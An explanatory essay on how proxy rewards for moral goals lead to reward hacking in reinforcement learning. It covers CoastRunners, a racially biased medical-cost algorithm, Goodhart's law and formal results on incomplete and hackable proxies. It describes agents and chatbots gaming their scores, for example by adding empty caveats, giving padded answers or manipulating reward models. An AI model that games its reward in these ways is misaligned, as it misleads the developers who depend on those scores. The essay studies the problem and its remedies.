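# Proxy Objectives for Moral Goals in Reinforcement Learning, and How They Lead to Reward Hacking

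## Moral goals and the measurable objectives that replace them

Reinforcement learning trains an AI system by trial and error. The system tries many ways of doing a task, a rule chosen by the designers scores each attempt, and the training procedure makes the actions that scored well more likely. Developers have used this method to build programs that play board games and control robots, and they now use it to shape how chatbots answer people. It works best when the score fully captures the goal, as in chess. Much of what people want from AI systems is harder to score, such as fairness in a lending system or honesty in a chatbot, because nobody has a formula for either.

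Designers therefore train on a proxy, which is something measurable that tends to go along with the goal, such as clicks in place of enjoyment or users' ratings in place of good advice. The correlation is imperfect, so a model can score well on the proxy without achieving the goal, and training hard on the proxy can produce such a model.

### Basic terms

The agent is the program that acts, for instance the driver of a simulated car. At each step it receives some information about its surroundings and takes an action, such as braking. Its policy is the rule, learned in training, by which it chooses its actions. A reward function, which may be a formula or another trained model, turns what happened into a number, the reward. The word carries no suggestion of pleasure. The return is the sum of the rewards over a whole attempt:

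G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step and T is the number of steps. Many systems shrink later rewards by a constant factor per step, so an early reward counts for more than the same reward later. Training searches for the policy with the highest average return. Many small rewards can therefore outweigh a large one, and a consideration missing from the reward function does not affect which policy ranks highest, however much the designers care about it.

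The intended goal is what the designers or the people affected want, whether or not anyone can write it down. These two groups may want different things. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, defines both the goal and the proxy as functions of a situation x and a response y. The true objective is r*(x, y), which nobody observes. Developers train on the proxy, r̃(x, y), which may come from human ratings, AI ratings or automatic checks. The proxy is misspecified whenever it ranks responses differently from r*. A proxy that doubled every true value would do no harm, since the best response would still score highest.

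The proxy gap is the set of cases in which the proxy and the intended goal rank behaviours differently. Reward hacking is scoring well on the proxy while serving the intended goal badly. The survey uses the term only when training makes the system produce more and more high-scoring outputs while it does worse on the true objective, so a single bad answer that scores well would not count.

The standard illustration is the video game CoastRunners, in which players race motorboats. The goal, as most people understand it, is to finish fast and ahead of the others, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course, not for progress round it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent the company trained on the score. The agent steered into an isolated lagoon and turned in a large circle, repeatedly knocking over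 the same three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored on average 20 per cent more than human players. Clark and Amodei had assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing the race, as it more or less does with human players, because they want to finish.

DeepMind (2020) traced the circling to reward shaping, which means rewarding an agent for intermediate steps so that it does not have to reach the finish by chance. Such rewards can change which policy is best. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) contains a simple model in which a small reward is enough to do this. In the model, the agent receives a reward of M for reaching the end, but then spends a very long time in an ordinary state before it can try again. The proxy also gives the agent M/20 for every step it spends in a state that is only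 a means to the end. As an illustration, if M is 100 and the wait is 1,000 steps, heading for the end earns about 0.1 per step, while staying at the means earns 5. The proxy therefore trains the agent never to go to the end, even though it values the end twenty times as highly as the means.

### Why moral goals resist a formula

Designers could probably fix the CoastRunners objective by rewarding the agent for finishing the race, and more for finishing early. Objectives that stand in for moral goals are harder to fix. In *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) compare the designer to lawmakers, whose statutes fill stacks of pages and still need people to interpret their spirit.

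Moral goals are hard to turn into rewards partly because most of them have more than one dimension. An official who sets distancing rules in an epidemic cares about infections, livelihoods and whether the public will accept the rules. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) bases one of its training tasks on a simulation of this choice, with a true reward that balances health, economic and political effects. To write down such a reward, somebody has to decide how many infections are as bad as one closed business, and measurement can't determine that number.

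A moral term can also require different things in different settings. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 comment from *Nature* in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus review some popular definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a system to give the same predictions, on average, to different groups. This has obvious appeal for university admissions, but for violent crime it would require equal arrest rates for women and men, although men are much more likely to commit the violence.

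Even within one setting, such as lending, reasonable people can disagree about whether a lender that satisfies a definition of fairness has acted fairly. Equality of opportunity, another of the definitions, requires a lender to approve the same share of reliable payers in every group, so that a disabled applicant who would repay has the same chance of approval as anyone else who would. Kusner and Loftus object that some employers discriminate against disabled people, which makes it harder for disabled people to repay, and that the definition leaves out this injustice.

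Some effects also appear late or go unobserved. A video platform registers a click at once, but whether a year of evenings on the platform left a viewer better off may become clear only much later, and usually never does. Hendrycks and colleagues add that short-term and long-term well-being often conflict, so an early measurement can be worse than none, and that people adapt quickly to changes in their lives, which cancels some of the intended improvement.

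None of this proves that no correct formula exists. In the philosophical paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth assumes for the sake of argument that there is one, a true utility function of any complexity that includes fairness and justice and settles all the trade-offs. Even then, proxies cause trouble, because the people who train the system cannot write the function down. Whether any such function could capture a moral goal is a separate and more contentious question.

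### Why designers substitute anyway

A training run may involve millions of attempts, too many for a panel of thoughtful people to judge, so scores must be easy to produce. They must also be frequent, because an agent that receives one score at the end of a year cannot tell which of its actions earned it. And they must be consistent, because a judge who scores the same behaviour high on Monday and low on Tuesday gives the training procedure contradictory feedback. Watch time meets all three requirements, while the viewer's well-being meets none. A platform logs watch time automatically, second by second, and by the same rule for every viewer.

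Pan and colleagues use the example of a recommender system, the software that picks what a platform shows next. Its engineers may care about users' well-being, but they use click-through rates or watch time instead, and YouTube came to overemphasise watch time at the expense of user satisfaction. OpenAI took a milder view of proxies in general, saying that easily measured ones often work well but sometimes lead to unwanted or even dangerous behaviour. That seems right, since *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* notes that early in training a high proxy score does go with real quality. A designer who refused every proxy would also have nothing to train on for most moral goals.

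### Kinds of proxy

Neth distinguishes three ways a proxy can fall short of the goal. Suppose true utility, meaning how good things are, is a function u(s₁, …, sₙ) of n features of the world. A subset proxy responds to only some of those features. For example, a university department uses a subset proxy if it counts publications but ignores how original they are.

A proxy can also include every relevant feature but weight them wrongly. Suppose the true value of a hospital ward's work is 3x + y, where x is pain relief and y is speed of discharge, but the hospital doesn't know the weights and scores wards by x + y. A ward with x = 2 and y = 5 has a true value of 11 and a score of 7, while a ward with x = 4 and y = 2 has a true value of 14 and a score of 6. The hospital therefore rewards the first ward, even though the second ward's work is more valuable.

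A correlated proxy measures something that has so far risen and fallen with the features that matter, but it measures none of those features themselves. For example, a funder might count citations because good research tends to attract them.

Pan and colleagues sort the errors by a slightly different scheme, which they explain with city traffic. Suppose the true reward penalises both commute time and acceleration, because acceleration raises carbon emissions. A misweighted proxy keeps both terms but penalises acceleration too little. A proxy with an ontological error uses a different quantity to capture the same concept, such as measuring congestion by average speed instead of average commute time. Average speed can stay high while commutes get longer, because a car stuck on a slip road loses time while the many cars already on the highway keep their speed. A proxy with a scope error measures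 the right quantity over too small a domain. For example, a city that monitors speeds only on its highways may push congestion onto local streets.

Misweighting is another name for the wrong-weights proxy. Ontological errors mostly correspond to correlated proxies, and scope errors are a special case of omission in which the missing features are streets or hours. But the match is loose. In the epidemic task, Pan and colleagues classify a proxy that ignores political cost as ontological, while in Neth's scheme it would be a subset proxy, and it could equally be described as a misweighting with a weight of zero. The distinctions matter most when someone repairs a proxy. Correcting wrong weights involves debating priorities, while correcting an omission requires a new measurement. For a correlated proxy, one has to ask whether the correlation holds for everyone.

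### Medical cost as a stand-in for medical need

Health systems in the United States run programmes that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to find the patients who would benefit most. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019) examined one widely used product. Its stated purpose was to predict health needs, but it predicted a patient's medical spending in the coming year.

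Obermeyer and colleagues had records from a large academic hospital on 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, covering 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of the risk score qualified for the programme automatically, and those above the 55th were referred to their own doctors to be considered for it. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients were therefore sicker than White patients with the same score, although the software did not use race.

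The scores predicted cost well. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 a year and White patients $4,995, and the two groups' costs were roughly equal across the whole range of scores. Testing the software against cost would therefore have suggested that it was unbiased. But cost understated Black patients' needs relative to White patients', since Black patients generated $1,801 less in spending per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. All the patients had insurance, so a lack of coverage can't explain the difference. Obermeyer and colleagues point to obstacles such as transport and childcare, to discrimination, and to lower trust in the health system.

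Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, describe the general case, in which a metric has several causes and the goal is related to only some of them. Spending depends on how ill people are and also on how easily they get care. If everyone had had the same access to care, spending would have been a tolerable measure of need. But access differed by race, so spending also differed by race among equally ill people.

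Obermeyer and colleagues estimated the effect with a simulation that replaced healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the group that qualified automatically from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. The simulation used patients' recorded illnesses, which no forecaster has in advance. The researchers also trained new predictors that differed only in their target. The highest-risk group was 14.1 per cent Black when the target was total cost, 21.0 per cent when it was avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7 per cent when it was active chronic conditions. Each predictor also did reasonably well on the other targets, so comparing their accuracy would have given little warning of how much the choice of target affected the group's racial makeup. *Representational Veracity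 in Data Science Health Research* concludes that cost would have passed conventional validity checks as a reliable measure, though it was not an ethically adequate one.

The programmes exist partly to save money, and for that purpose the manufacturer's choice to predict future cost was reasonable. Obermeyer and colleagues accept this, but answer that the programmes work mainly by preventing acute crises and do not reduce costs across the board. The two sides therefore disagreed about the programmes' goal as well as how to measure it. Doctors made the final decision on many enrolments but did little to correct the racial disparity. Black patients made up 19.2 per cent of those enrolled, against 18.3 per cent in a simulation that drew patients at random within each band of the risk score.

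This was a prediction system, not a reinforcement learner, so it took no actions and received no reward. Nobody altered spending to raise a score. The case therefore shows the gap between the proxy and the goal before any agent exploits it. An agent that a hospital rewarded for lowering costs could exploit that gap, for example by making appointments harder to get.

### Kerr, Goodhart and the present positions

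Scholars of human institutions described the problem long before AI developers encountered it. In 1975 the management scholar Steven Kerr published "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B", whose examples include universities that hope for good teaching but reward research. The same year, the economist Charles Goodhart told a conference in Sydney that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". He had in mind central banks, which had targeted the measures of the money supply that tracked incomes and inflation most steadily, and then saw those relationships break down the most. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he calls the remark a humorous throwaway line based on limited observation. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave it the form most people quote: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Steele (1999) points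 out in *What is Goodhart's Law?* that such regularities can be real and still depend on the institutions in place when the data were collected.

Manheim and Garrabrant find at least four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. Selecting for a high score also selects for errors that by chance raise the score, and this is true of any imperfect measure. The relationship between the measure and the goal may also no longer hold at very high scores. Acting on the measure directly can break its link with the goal, as when a teacher raises grades by altering them. And other people may game the measure for their own ends, as in the story, perhaps a legend, that residents of colonial India bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

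A professor whose university rewards research may still care about teaching, although people too can let a metric displace their values, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. A trained agent has no such second motive unless its training gave it one. There are four main proposals for dealing with this. The first is to write moral requirements into the reward function, so that the agent loses reward for unfair or harmful conduct. The second is to learn the goal from human judgement, such as people's choices between two answers, instead of specifying it by hand. The third is to limit how hard training optimises the proxy, on the view that almost any proxy will diverge from the goal. *Defining and characterizing reward gaming* supplies a proof for this view. The fourth is to stop treating moral goals as quantities to maximise, on the view that they are not quantities of that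 kind.

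## How optimising an incomplete objective produces reward hacking

Optimising a proxy that leaves something out can still do good for a while. A video platform that optimises watch time may first stop recommending videos that nobody enjoys, which helps viewers, and later start recommending videos that people regret watching. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a mathematical model in which optimising a fixed objective produces both the early benefit and the later harm.

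### A model of an incomplete proxy

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, s = (s₁, …, sₙ), one for each feature that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound. A cost function c(s) rises with every feature, and because resources are finite, only states within a cost limit are feasible.

True utility u(s) depends on all n features, while the subset proxy depends on only some of them. Both functions increase when any one of their features increases and the others stay fixed. An optimiser starts from the present state and moves through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible, regardless of what happens to the omitted features.

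Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a recommender system with four features: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of their values. The squares of these values can add up to at most 100, which represents users' limited attention and the limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and community well-being extremely hard, so the designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy.

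The limit applies to the squares of the feature values, so each one-unit increase in a feature uses more of the budget than the last. Raising revenue from 2 to 3 uses 5 units of the budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15. The table shows one path the system could take, with illustrative numbers. No feature can fall below zero, the proxy is the sum of revenue and engagement quality, and the platform starts with plenty of diversity and well-being.

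| Stage | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.00 | 6.00 | 4.00 | 16.00 |
| Spare capacity used up | 3.74 | 6.00 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| Best state | 5.00 | 5.00 | 10.00 | 20.00 |
| Past the best state | 6.50 | 2.78 | 13.00 | 18.57 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.07 | 0.00 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

At the start the squares add up to only 80, so the system can use the spare capacity to raise revenue and engagement without reducing diversity or well-being. After that, any further increase lowers those two features. These trades are still worth making at first, because revenue and engagement are low and raising them takes little from the other two. Over-optimisation begins once all four features stand at 5. Further trades then do more harm than good, but the system continues because each one still raises the proxy score.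 Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell tried every pair of the four features as the proxy, and in each case true utility eventually fell below its starting level.

### Why omitted features fall to their minimum

In the table, diversity and well-being end at zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation settles on a final state, every feature missing from the proxy is at its lower bound in that state, regardless of the particular numbers used.

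The proof works by contradiction. Suppose the optimiser has reached the highest possible proxy score while community well-being is still above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would not change the proxy score, because the proxy omits well-being, but it would free some of the budget, because every feature uses some of it. A small enough increase in revenue would then fit within the budget and raise the proxy score, so the original score was not the highest possible. The same reasoning applies to every other omitted feature.

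This argument depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is that the proxy can always rise further. If it levelled off once revenue hit a target, the optimiser would gain nothing from further cuts to well-being. The second is that every omitted feature competes with the measured ones for resources. On a hospital ward where kindness also speeds recovery, a manager whose bonus depended on fast recovery would gain nothing by cutting kindness to the minimum. But many moral goals do compete with what people measure. For example, an honest answer is often less pleasing than a flattering one.

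Neth points out that the proof does not rely on how true utility depends on the measured features, so it also covers correlated proxies, such as citation counts used by a research funder. If the funder cares only about originality, and originality and citations compete for researchers' time, fully optimising for citations would drive originality to its minimum, no matter how closely the two were correlated beforehand.

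### Happiness and beauty

Driving an omitted feature to its minimum isn't always harmful. In one of Neth's examples, two features x and y can add up to at most 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy is y alone. Each unit of x given up allows one more unit of y, which adds twice as much utility, so maximising the proxy also maximises true utility. An argument against proxies therefore also needs a premise about how much the omitted features matter.

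Neth's main example is a world with two features, happiness x and beauty y. Neither can fall below zero, the budget constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is x + y. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is x alone.

Splitting the budget equally between happiness (x) and beauty (y) gives the highest true utility. Then 2ˣ and 2ʸ are both 10, so x and y are both log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32, and true utility is about 6.64. Maximising the proxy instead reduces beauty to zero. Since 2⁰ = 1, this leaves 19 units of the budget for happiness, so x and true utility are both log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25.

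People end up clearly worse off if the world started at (3, 3), with a utility of 6, but slightly better off if it started at (2, 2), with a utility of 4. Even in the second case, they would have been much better off if the optimiser had stopped earlier. If it first raises happiness from 2 to 4 and leaves beauty at 2, it uses exactly the whole budget and utility reaches 6, but everything it does after that lowers utility.

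Neth defines two measures of the damage. Ideal proxy loss is the utility of the best feasible state minus the utility of the state where the proxy is highest. Here it is 6.64 − 4.25, or about 2.40 using unrounded values. Actual proxy loss is the utility of the starting state minus the utility of that proxy-optimal state. It is about 1.75 when the starting state is (3, 3) and about −0.25, a gain, when it is (2, 2).

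Ideal proxy loss also limits how much utility it is worth giving up for better measurement. If finding and maximising the true utility function means giving up k units of utility, doing so beats using the proxy whenever k is less than the ideal proxy loss. In this world, it is worth giving up as much as 2.40 units to have beauty taken into account. This comparison requires k and the value in question to share a common scale, which is a demanding assumption when that value is fairness or dignity.

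### How much the omitted features have to matter

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's own premise is a condition that Neth calls Compactness. Ignoring the lower bounds for now, it requires that for any given level of utility, the set of states that are within the budget and at least that good is closed and bounded. Anyone who keeps changing the world in one direction must therefore eventually run out of resources or make things worse than that level. The condition tends to hold when each additional unit of a feature adds less benefit, or uses more of the budget, than the last.

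Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if Compactness holds, fully optimising any incomplete proxy brings utility to or below any given level, however low, provided that an omitted feature can fall far enough. They also prove that without Compactness, this is not guaranteed for every incomplete proxy and every level.

Neth objects to the proviso. The world of happiness and beauty satisfies Compactness, but optimising the proxy from (2, 2) slightly increases utility because beauty cannot fall below zero. If beauty's lower bound were −10, optimising the same proxy would reduce utility to about −5.68. The theorem therefore shows that proxies would be disastrous if things could get bad enough, but it doesn't show whether they can.

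Neth also argues that Compactness excludes too much. It fails for any utility function with a floor, meaning a limit to how bad things can be. Every feasible state is at least as good as the floor, and the set of feasible states is unbounded once the lower bounds are ignored. But a floor need not make proxies any safer. Neth replaces x + y with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 and ranks states the same way. The best state is still about (3.32, 3.32) and the proxy still leads to a world without beauty, but Compactness no longer holds. A hospital shouldn't have to decide whether there is a worst possible amount of suffering before it can judge whether its metrics are dangerous.

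Neth proposes two other conditions. Minimal Balance requires that in every best feasible state, at least one omitted feature is above its minimum. Maximising the proxy drives all the omitted features to their minimum, so under Minimal Balance it never leads to a best state, and ideal proxy loss is positive. Actual Balance is stronger. It requires that some omitted feature is above its minimum now, and that every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. Maximising the proxy then leaves people worse off than doing nothing, and actual proxy loss is positive. Happiness and beauty satisfy Minimal Balance from any starting state, but they satisfy Actual Balance from (3, 3) and not from (2, 2).

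The three conditions also make different assumptions about value. Compactness requires utility to be measurable in the way temperature is, on a scale that is fixed except for the choice of zero and unit. Actual Balance requires only that states can be ranked as better or worse, and the ranking may be incomplete. Minimal Balance requires even less, only that some states are best. Somebody who doubts that justice can be measured in units can therefore accept either of Neth's conditions.

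Neth supports Minimal Balance by comparing the features to parties bargaining over a fixed sum, where a good settlement would be unlikely to give nothing to every party absent from the negotiation. The argument for Actual Balance is that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded, and that there may be reasons for the way things are. This is more persuasive for some features than for others. If a medical chatbot is mostly honest today, it is hard to imagine a gain in friendliness that would make up for losing all honesty. But where things are already very bad, even maximising a crude proxy, such as the number of children vaccinated, might improve matters a great deal. The conclusion follows almost immediately from Actual Balance and the theorem about omitted features, so most of the disagreement will be about whether Actual Balance holds in a given case.

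All these results describe where optimisation ends up if it continues for long enough. Without further assumptions, they don't establish how soon the harm begins. Actual Balance is compatible with either a long period of improvement or a decline from the first step, so remedies that stop early or change the proxy along the way could still work. Neth adds that outside events or a lack of control may keep the omitted features from ever reaching their minimum, but thinks it unwise to rely on that.

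### Why almost every proxy can be hacked

The results so far depend on resources being scarce. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (also titled *Defining and characterizing reward gaming*), Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked more generally whether there is any proxy for which a higher score can never mean a worse outcome.

Let J₁(π) be the average true return of a policy π, and J₂(π) its average proxy return. Skalse and colleagues call the two reward functions hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

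J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

That is, π scores higher on the proxy, but π′ scores higher on the true reward. If no such pair exists, the reward functions are unhackable. An unhackable proxy may give the same score to two policies of different true value, as long as it never reverses their order. Proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does are unhackable, as are proxies that give every policy the same score, but neither kind is of much interest. A useful simplification would lie between these two.

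Simplifications of this kind seem easy to find. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot cleaning an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1. Suppose the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or does not, this proxy is unhackable. A higher proxy score means at least one more clean room among those two, and the most the robot can lose in exchange is a clean kitchen. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, even though they are together worth twice as much. So it seems that designers can safely leave out anything that matters little enough.

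That lesson no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, and only half the time, so it averages 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. Another policy always cleans only the kitchen, which gives it a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1. The first policy has the higher proxy score but the second has the higher true value, so the proxy that counted two rooms is hackable after all. This is so even if the kitchen matters very little, because some policy would clean the attic so rarely that a clean kitchen was still worth more.

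The general reason is that return is linear in visit counts. The visit count F(s, a) of a policy is the average number of times it takes action a in situation s, with later visits counting for less if later rewards do. A policy's average return is the reward for each action in each situation, multiplied by its visit count and added up:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) · F(s, a)

Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts. Return is linear in these counts, so policies with the same true return lie on flat, parallel planes, as do policies with the same proxy return. If the two sets of planes are parallel and their returns rise in the same direction, the two reward functions rank all policies alike. If one set is tilted relative to the other, even slightly, there is always a small step that raises the proxy return and lowers the true return, so the proxy ranks the policies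 before and after that step in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) reaches the same result by comparing the slopes of the two returns at each policy, a method that also works where return is not linear.

Suppose a chatbot's true reward is helpfulness plus honesty, and the proxy gives honesty a weight of 0.9. A change that adds 0.95 units of helpfulness and removes 1 unit of honesty raises the proxy return by 0.05 and lowers the true return by 0.05. The harm is small because the weights are almost right, but the proxy is still hackable, since the definition covers small and catastrophic harms alike.

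Skalse and colleagues prove the result for any set of policies that includes some policy together with all sufficiently small variations on it. The set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, meets this condition. The result also holds for the set of policies that come close to the best possible return and the set of policies that are nearly free of randomness, because both still leave room for small variations. This matters for moral goals because designers often hope to give a system a narrow task and leave broader values out of its reward. If those broader values are the true reward, the narrow reward is a hackable proxy for them.

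There are exceptions when the choice of policies is restricted. Skalse and colleagues show that for any finite set of policies, there is always an unhackable proxy between the two uninteresting extremes. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds the small correction that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line. If there are finitely many situations and actions, the set of policies that never act at random is finite, so the result applies to it. To find the proxy, one gradually changes the true reward function towards its opposite and stops at the first point where two policies that used to differ are tied. No two policies have swapped order by then, so the new function is unhackable.

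But this method starts from the true reward function, which the designers lack, and the proxy it finds may be barely simpler than the original. Skalse and colleagues examined a tiny environment with two situations and two actions, which allows four non-random policies. They counted 12 rankings of these policies that some reward function could produce. In each ranking, only one pair of policies could be tied without making all four equal. A guarantee for non-random policies would also be of limited use to chatbot developers, because chatbots usually pick their words partly at random.

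The result shows that a pair of policies exists in which the worse one scores higher on the proxy, but not that training will ever move from the better one to the worse one. In Skalse and colleagues' words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition also counts policies that score badly on the proxy but very well on the true objective, even when training is unlikely to find them, such as a dishwashing robot's policy that solves climate change. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates a less strict definition, under which a proxy reasonably correlated with the true objective is hackable only if maximising it does worse on that objective than a trusted reference policy.

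Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often further optimisation of a proxy reward begins to lower the true return. They generated small artificial environments, such as grids and branching trees, with random pairs of true and proxy rewards, then increased the optimisation strength step by step. In 19.3 per cent of the experiments, true return peaked and then fell.

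The tilted sheets help explain why the early stages usually go well. If the proxy's direction of steepest increase is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's, moving along it raises both returns. But the possible visit counts fill a solid with flat faces, and the optimiser eventually reaches one. From there it can only move along the surface in whatever direction still raises the proxy, and that direction may lower the true return. The figure of 19.3 per cent indicates that over-optimisation is common even in simple settings, though far from universal. It is not the chance that a real proxy will fail, since nobody designs rewards at random.

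### How selection breaks a correlation

The models above treat the proxy as a known function of the world. But designers may not know why a proxy has correlated with the goal. Each of the four mechanisms that Manheim and Garrabrant list can break such a correlation, including one with a moral goal.

Regressional failure comes from measurement error. Suppose a foundation wants to fund the programmes that relieve the most suffering. For each programme it has an estimate M, which equals the true effect G plus a random error. The highest estimates will tend to include favourable errors. If true effects and errors both follow bell curves of the same width, centred on zero, a programme with an estimate of 10 has an expected effect of 5.

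Manheim and Garrabrant consider this failure unavoidable with any inexact measure, whereas *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that it may be the easiest kind to overcome, using Bayesian statistics. Both views are partly right. The foundation can learn to expect 5 instead of 10, but if all its estimates are equally noisy, the correction doesn't change their order, and it funds the same programmes as before. If the errors are bell-shaped, choosing the top programme is still better than choosing at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that this can change when errors take extreme values more often than true effects do. Among the very highest estimates, a higher estimate may then go with a smaller effect, so the most stringent selection does the most damage.

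In extremal failure, the correlation was real but held only in the range where people observed it. For example, a company might offer a chatbot as a companion for lonely people. Its first users talk to it for up to an hour a day, and those who talk more might also feel less lonely. If the company then trains the chatbot to lengthen conversations, some users may end up talking to it for ten hours a day, and longer conversations could then mean that they have stopped seeing their friends. The company's data would not have shown this, because nobody had yet talked to the chatbot for that long. Manheim and Garrabrant separate cases where the original estimate was too simple, such as a straight line fitted to a curve, from cases where the relationship itself changes beyond some point. More careful statistics can help in the first case, but in the second, even a perfect description of the first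 users would be misleading about heavier use.

Causal failure occurs when someone raises the proxy in a way that does not advance the goal. Advisers who think carefully tend to give honest advice and to mention what they are unsure about. A developer who notices this might reward a chatbot for expressing uncertainty. The chatbot can then learn to add "I may be wrong" to every answer, even when it has excellent grounds for confidence, and become no more honest. The reward acts only on the caveats, not on the careful thinking that led the advisers both to add them and to be honest. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a similar example for reward models, which are neural networks that developers train to predict people's judgements and then use as the reward function. Informative answers may be both better and longer, so a reward model can learn to give longer answers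 higher scores, and training on those scores then produces long answers that are no better.

Adversarial failure involves another agent with its own goals. Suppose a social network wants to protect its users from abuse, and it removes posts that receive many complaints. Complaints may have been a fair guide to abuse when little depended on them. Once they can silence a person, organised groups have a reason to file them against people they dislike, and the network may remove the posts of the users it meant to protect. A trained system can also be the adversary if it learns to manipulate whatever scores it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not expect to observe this because its models were too weak, and it warned that its findings might not hold for stronger ones.

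Several of these failures can happen at once, and they call for different precautions. The foundation can discount its estimates, and the companion company can watch closely as its users move beyond the range it has studied. The developer can test whether caveats appear where the chatbot is unreliable. The social network's problem is harder, because records from before the policy may contain few false complaints, and people will adapt to its next rule.

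## The case for writing moral requirements into the reward

If optimisation minimises whatever the objective leaves out, the most direct remedy is to add it to the objective. A company that wants careful delivery robots can penalise them for collisions as well as reward them for deliveries. Supporters of this position want developers to state moral requirements openly, as terms in the reward or as limits on what an agent may do, and then train on them.

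Anyone can inspect a written requirement. A disability group can read the robot's penalty for collisions, ask whether it covers wheelchairs and object that it is too small. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2023), in *Hybrid Approaches for Moral Value Alignment in AI Agents*, add that explicit rules translate directly from a moral framework and give regulators something to enforce. A preference that a neural network has learned from thousands of examples offers neither advantage. An explicit target helps even when it is the wrong one. Because the hospital software was explicitly designed to predict cost instead of need, Obermeyer and colleagues could trace its racial bias to that one choice and measure what other targets would have done.

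A reward that leaves out collisions gives them a weight of zero, and few people would defend that number if they saw it written down. Opponents may object that nobody knows how heavily to weigh a collision against a late parcel, but leaving collisions out also sets a weight.

### A moral term in the task reward

The simplest method adds a moral term to the reward for the task. Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi trained language models this way to play the iterated prisoner's dilemma. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gains by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. Singh (2026), in *Does Moral Reasoning Training Help or Hurt?*, writes their reward as

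R = R_env + α · R_action

Here R_env is the payoff from the game, R_action is a moral score for the chosen move, and α is the weight on that score. A designer who cares about duties might make R_action a penalty for defecting against a player who has just cooperated. A designer who cares about total welfare might make it the two players' combined payoff. In both cases the moral theory takes up one line, and a critic can replace that line without changing the rest.

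The weight on the moral penalty, α, matters as much as the moral theory behind it. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that cooperating with a cooperator earns 3 points, defecting against one earns 5, and the penalty for defecting is 3 points multiplied by α. Defecting still earns more than cooperating in that round when α is 0.5 (5 − 1.5 = 3.5 points), but less when α is 1 (5 − 3 = 2 points).

### Ethical embedding

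Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, calculate the weight instead of guessing it. Their method, ethical embedding, looks for a weight at which every optimal policy is also ethically optimal, meaning that it earns the highest possible moral return and, subject to that, the highest task return. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, gives the combined reward as

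R₀ + w_e (R_N + R_E)

R₀ is the task reward, R_N penalises breaches of a norm, R_E rewards praiseworthy acts, and w_e is the ethical weight.

Dargasz's test world shows how the calculation works. A robot has to carry a package over a narrow bridge. If it bumps into people there, it may push them into the river, and anyone in the water drowns unless the robot pulls them out in time. Suppose one person is on the bridge, another is already in the river, and the robot has three options, with invented scores. Rushing across and knocking the first person in gets a task score of 10 and a moral score of −1. Crossing carefully but ignoring the person in the river gets 9 and 0. Crossing carefully and stopping for the rescue gets 6 and 1.

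The totals are 10 − w_e, 9 and 6 + w_e. With a weight of 2 they come to 8, 9 and 8, so training favours the robot that crosses politely but lets somebody drown. Any weight above 3 makes the rescue the best option. Raising the weight further doesn't change the best option, because the rescue already has the highest moral score available.

This improves on choosing α by intuition because a large enough task reward can no longer outweigh the moral term. However, the guarantee covers only the moral reward as written, so if R_N and R_E rank conduct wrongly, the agent will follow the wrong ranking.

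### The robot that is paid for rescues

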